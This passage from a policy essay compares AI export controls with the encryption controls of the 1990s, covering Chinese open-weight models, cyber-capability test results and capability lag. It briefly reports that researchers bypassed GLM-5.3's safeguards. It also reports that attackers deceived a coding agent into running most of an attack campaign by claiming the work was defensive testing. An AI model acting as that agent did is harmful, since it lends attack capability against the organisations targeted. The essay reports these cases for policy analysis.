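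Schneier also wanted governments to treat AI models differently from encryption. He saw strong encryption as a protection that people needed, so the existence of foreign products was one more reason to leave it alone. If every country had adopted the same backdoor law, the survey's argument would have lost most of its force, but his objection that backdoors weaken security would still have applied. He considered models like Fable both dangerous and useful, and wanted international constraints on the companies building them.

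### The Crypto Wars as a precedent

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, say the encryption controls of the 1990s failed because knowledge spread through academic publications and open-source software while industry pressure mounted. They expect the same difficulty with open-weight models, which people can copy at almost no cost. But they take the June directive as proof that a country with leading AI developers can cut off everyone else's access to hosted models in days.

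They find satellite navigation a closer parallel for hosted models. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. If AI follows this pattern, restrictions will help create foreign alternatives, much as the 1990s export controls helped Brokat in Germany. A count taken when a control begins would then underestimate the alternatives available later.

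Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, which shares its main title with the LessWrong post, argues that restrictions can push people towards unsupervised use, such as running modified models on their own computers or turning to foreign providers. Among other evidence, Gomes cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This suggests that people get round rules when it is easy, but breaking an employer's rule is much less risky than breaking export law. Gomes still wants control, through safeguards built into AI chips and an international body.

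Other writers who recall the encryption dispute do not conclude that controls on AI must fail. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on military uses of AI, notes that the dispute ended in liberalisation and argues that effective export controls on AI would have to focus on training data. In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with encryption, nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering. For AI that is easy to obtain but could do great harm, Vermeer thought the governance of genetic engineering might be a suitable model and advised caution about copying the governance of encryption.

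### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model, on 16 July 2026. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling American models and the Treasury threatened sanctions, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, reports that parts of the administration were considering restrictions on Americans' use of Chinese models prompted a letter from 77 companies and organisations on 24 July. The letter asked Washington to avoid broad or premature restrictions on open weights.

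Anthropic did not sign the letter, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this three days later in *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that stopping American businesses from using open models would not prevent cyberattacks or biological attacks, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Schneier and his coauthors had raised much the same objection to backdoor laws.

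Amodei did not extend the argument to every control. He wanted to keep powerful chips out of China, calling this "the most efficient and direct way" to stop its government from overtaking the United States in AI. He also supported cracking down on large-scale distillation and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He added that testing would have to be global to be effective.

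Some critics worried more about limits on American open models. A Just Security article argued that shutting down their development probably would not slow China's progress, and would lead other countries to build on Chinese models. Tech Policy Press's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* called a ban on open models "a terrible idea", but argued that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks.

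People who favour action against Chinese models often worry about dependence on China, a concern that the argument about criminals switching products does not address. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned that widespread adoption of these models would give the Chinese Communist Party leverage and spread security weaknesses (CNAS, 2026). It wanted the government to consider "what Chinese systems can do, not just how far behind they are".

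The chairmen of two House committees made a similar case in a November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). They recalled that American carriers had bought cheap network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE despite official warnings, and that Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. "The response came far too late", they wrote. They expected AI models to be harder to remove, because companies can copy, adapt and rename them. The chairmen saw the spread of open models as a reason to act early, whereas Castro had treated it as a reason not to restrict them. A rule meant to stop ordinary businesses from becoming dependent on these models can succeed if those businesses comply, even when criminals ignore it.

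Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models outright or put their developers on a trade blacklist for distillation. The government was relying on narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases, while Anthropic made its models harder to distil. The main recommendations in the House chairmen's report were to build American alternatives, find out which models companies are running, share information about threats, penalise illicit distillation and work with allies.

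Export controls also moved away from published model weights. In September, Khawam (2026) argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work only "at the right chokepoints". In November the US government further restricted Chinese companies' access to American chips, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*.

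## Where AI models resemble encryption products and where they differ

Castro's 2024 comparison lacked foreign candidates to replace American models, but by the summer of 2026 there were several. The strongest were Chinese, and government laboratories had begun to test them.

### When a substitute is good enough

An encryption program is good enough once nobody can break it. A user whose program handles 128-bit keys properly gains almost nothing from a competing program with longer keys, so Schneier's argument holds if there is one adequate foreign product for each purpose. Some uses of an AI model, such as summarising customer records, also require only a fixed level of ability, but in competitive uses a model is useful only if it is better than the other side's.

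Kimi K3, the Moonshot model at the centre of the July dispute over open weights, shows the difference. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The first test, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks based on known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. It measures how far a model gets towards a working attack, and the highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target. The second test is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers, and it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

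| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Tasks ending in arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026), and the other figures come from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. The previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 in the network.

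Kimi K3 would be a poor substitute for an intelligence agency that needs to break into a major browser, because it never turned a V8 flaw into full control. It would serve a criminal better who already has a foothold in a small, badly defended company. One success in ten sounds low, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

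1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a success probability of *p* = 0.1, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success and 22 give 90%. A model that succeeds six times in ten needs three attempts to pass 90%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that failures alert nobody. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real companies may be harder to attack repeatedly. Ten runs are too few to estimate *p* precisely.

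UK AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary and based Kimi K3's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone. They switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal with an ordinary account on an American service would meet refusals that the testers did not, so the practical gap for that user is probably smaller than the gap in scores.

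Within weeks, on 14 August, Z.ai announced a stronger substitute, GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview had done in April. It produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest in stressing the dangers of open rivals, but CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber tasks.

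By October the best American models had improved. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment that was not identical. GLM-5.3 was therefore close to an adequate substitute for Mythos Preview as of April, but it could not match the best model in October.

Buyers can measure an AI model's ability by trying it, whereas Schneier and his coauthors could not measure the quality of 546 foreign encryption products from their marketing material. Hidden faults are harder to find in both models and encryption products. The House Homeland Security Committee warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Crypto AG's customers faced a similar problem, because the company sold them encryption machines with hidden weaknesses.

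### Who can make the alternatives

A few skilled people with ordinary computers can write an encryption program, and the 2016 survey found products from 55 countries. Training a leading AI model, by contrast, takes large numbers of specialised chips. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced systems. They add that the cost of keeping up with the best models at least doubles every year and may more than triple.

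The result of a survey like Schneier's would depend on how capable a model had to be to get onto the list. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes a dataset that gives many models a capability score and records the country of each developer, so anyone could repeat the count at different thresholds. With no threshold, the list would probably be long and international. Near the top, it would shrink to something like this:

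| Country | Leading developers | Usual form of release |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI | Hosted |
| China | Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba | Open-weight |

The table includes only developers that government testers or Woodward and Rogoyski single out, so it is not a complete count. Even if it misses several, there are far fewer AI developers than the 587 companies and projects in the encryption survey.

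A coalition of governments could regulate leading AI models more completely than encryption products because the models are concentrated in fewer countries. Matching backdoor laws in five countries would still have left 420 encryption products outside their reach. The United States and China together could regulate nearly every leading model, but they are each other's main rivals in AI and have not agreed on common limits.

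The United States can also limit the supply of substitutes, which it could not do with encryption. It already restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department released an interim rule to stop this, which the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule brings the limits on using chips remotely closer to the limits on shipping them.

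Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind their competitors because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The forecast is early, but it points to a kind of control that Schneier had no reason to consider in his survey, one that delays the next foreign alternative.

The Chinese models may also depend on the American ones. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on distillation. It cited federal investigations that found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. If that is right, restricting access to a hosted model could also slow the development of foreign substitutes. Foreign encryption developers did not depend on American products in this way,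 because the algorithms were published.

### Copies that nobody can recall

AI models most closely resemble encryption products in that nobody can recall a file once other people have copied it. AISI notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model. Outsiders can also remove its safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The House committee put the cost of removing them entirely at a few thousand dollars of computing.

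The resemblance is weaker in using and improving the copies. An encryption program runs on almost any phone or laptop. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, so most people would have to rent specialised hardware to run it. That gives governments another point where they can intervene, though perhaps not a secure one. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe expects a black market in hosted access to open models, like the existing ones in malware and stolen passwords.

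Volunteers continued to maintain the encryption program TrueCrypt after its developers abandoned it. Volunteers can also adapt Kimi K3 cheaply, but they cannot train its successor without a large data centre. A copied model keeps its abilities but falls further behind the best models as they improve.

Khawam thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The controls tried in 2026 suggest two, which are the chips needed to train or run a model and access to a model that its developer still hosts. The June directive showed that controls on hosted access can work within a day. As Khawam notes, the directive depended on treating that access as an export. This is a less obvious reading of the word than shipping a chip abroad. A third possible chokepoint is the transfer of weights before publication, which the diffusion rule would have covered.

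### Who uses Chinese models, and why

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely. As part of their investigation, they requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also found that much of the use was hard to track, because a renamed model can be built into other products without any sign of its origin.

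Any estimate of a model's share of usage is therefore uncertain. Download counts include people who try a model once and omit copies passed on privately, while sales figures for hosted access omit companies that run the model on their own machines. Neither measure would distinguish a business seeking a lower price from a user avoiding a restriction.

For American businesses, the explanation is mostly price. The committees themselves cite cost, customisation and performance close to the best models. AISI found that a long simulated network attack cost about $85 on two of Anthropic's Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those are advertised prices, and the DeepSeek model did not get as far. But on shorter tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28. A Mozilla study also found that Chinese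 open models were much cheaper and about four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

Ordinary American companies could buy American models throughout this period, apart from the eighteen days in June when the government restricted two of them. Their use of Chinese models is therefore a sign of competition, not evasion. Williams (2026) warned of this kind of competition in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, writing that America's bet on the most advanced models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. This use is still relevant to the switching argument, because businesses that already run a Chinese model could easily use more of it if Washington cut off an American one.

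There is less evidence about attackers. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent against roughly thirty organisations, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. The operators had told the agent that it was doing defensive testing, and it carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. These capable attackers chose to use a hosted American model, where the developer could see their activity, when they might have run an open one in private. A year later someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

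The Korean case shows that open models are good enough for some serious crimes. It doesn't show that the attacker chose DeepSeek because of a control on American models, since DeepSeek was also cheaper and easier to use without supervision. Attackers have had more reason to switch since GLM-5.3 appeared, but two cases can't show how many have switched.

### What a few months are worth

Estimates of the capability lag, the time before a comparable open-weight model appears, vary with the model and the test.

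| Source | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag behind leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading models since January 2026 | Overall | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 months |
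| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

CAISI based its two estimates of GLM-5.2's lag on the release dates of the American models that GLM-5.2 matched, GPT-5.2 overall and Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index. CAISI and Barry differ by two or three months on the same model, GLM-5.3, which is a large difference relative to such a short lag.

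None of these figures measures the effect of a government control, because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI were already keeping their weights private for their own reasons and the lag existed without an export rule on their models. The lag does give a rough idea of how long a ban on a new model could matter. A ban might lengthen it by making distillation harder, but nobody has measured by how much.

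In cybersecurity, even a few months can be useful if defenders have the restricted model and attackers do not. Fasano and colleagues say that Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview helped trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models reached attackers. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it. Suppose that this takes *T* months from the day the restricted model appears, and that attackers get an equivalent after *L* months. The flaw is then exposed to attackers using such a model for

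max(*T* − *L*, 0) months.

If the lag is four months, a browser flaw that takes two months to fix is fixed before the attacks begin. A hospital device that takes a year to update is exposed for eight months instead of twelve. For equipment that nobody will ever update, the lag only postpones the attacks.

Delay can also lose value as models get faster. In June, Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview could turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack in hours instead of weeks. Publishing a fix reveals to attackers where the flaw was, so once they have such a model, users who are slow to install updates have much less time to do so. A head start helps most with flaws that defenders can find and completely repair before attackers get such a model.

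The lag does not help defenders who, like everyone else, are denied access to the most advanced models. Saxe complained in the summer that attackers were gaining open models close to the best while many defenders could not use Mythos. The June directive made this worse for defenders outside the United States. The lag also matters little for attacks that don't need an advanced model. The AI-run campaigns that Woodward and Rogoyski reviewed exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

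### If China stopped publishing its models

The claim that foreign open-weight models will defeat American controls depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish them. State policy has encouraged this so far. The House Homeland Security Committee says that China's State Council ordered the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that state funds and subsidised computing help developers bear heavy losses. But the committee also says that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. New licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

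Chinese developers have begun to hold back dangerous abilities themselves. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that in October Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it still planned to publish. Z.ai's delay achieved little, because Anthropic's researchers easily got past the safeguards. Reducing a model's abilities may last longer, though users might be able to train some of them back in.

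If China stopped publishing open-weight models, existing copies of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 would be unaffected. But most of the supply of newer open-weight models would be cut off, and other countries could not quickly replace it without far more computing power. No single government could have done this to the encryption products in Schneier's survey. If Germany, the largest foreign producer, had banned all of its products, more than 430 foreign products would have remained. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models to smaller countries as a hedge against losing access to American ones, but warn that this hedge is more politically exposed than people commonly assume. A country that relied on it would depend on Beijing's export policy as well as Washington's.
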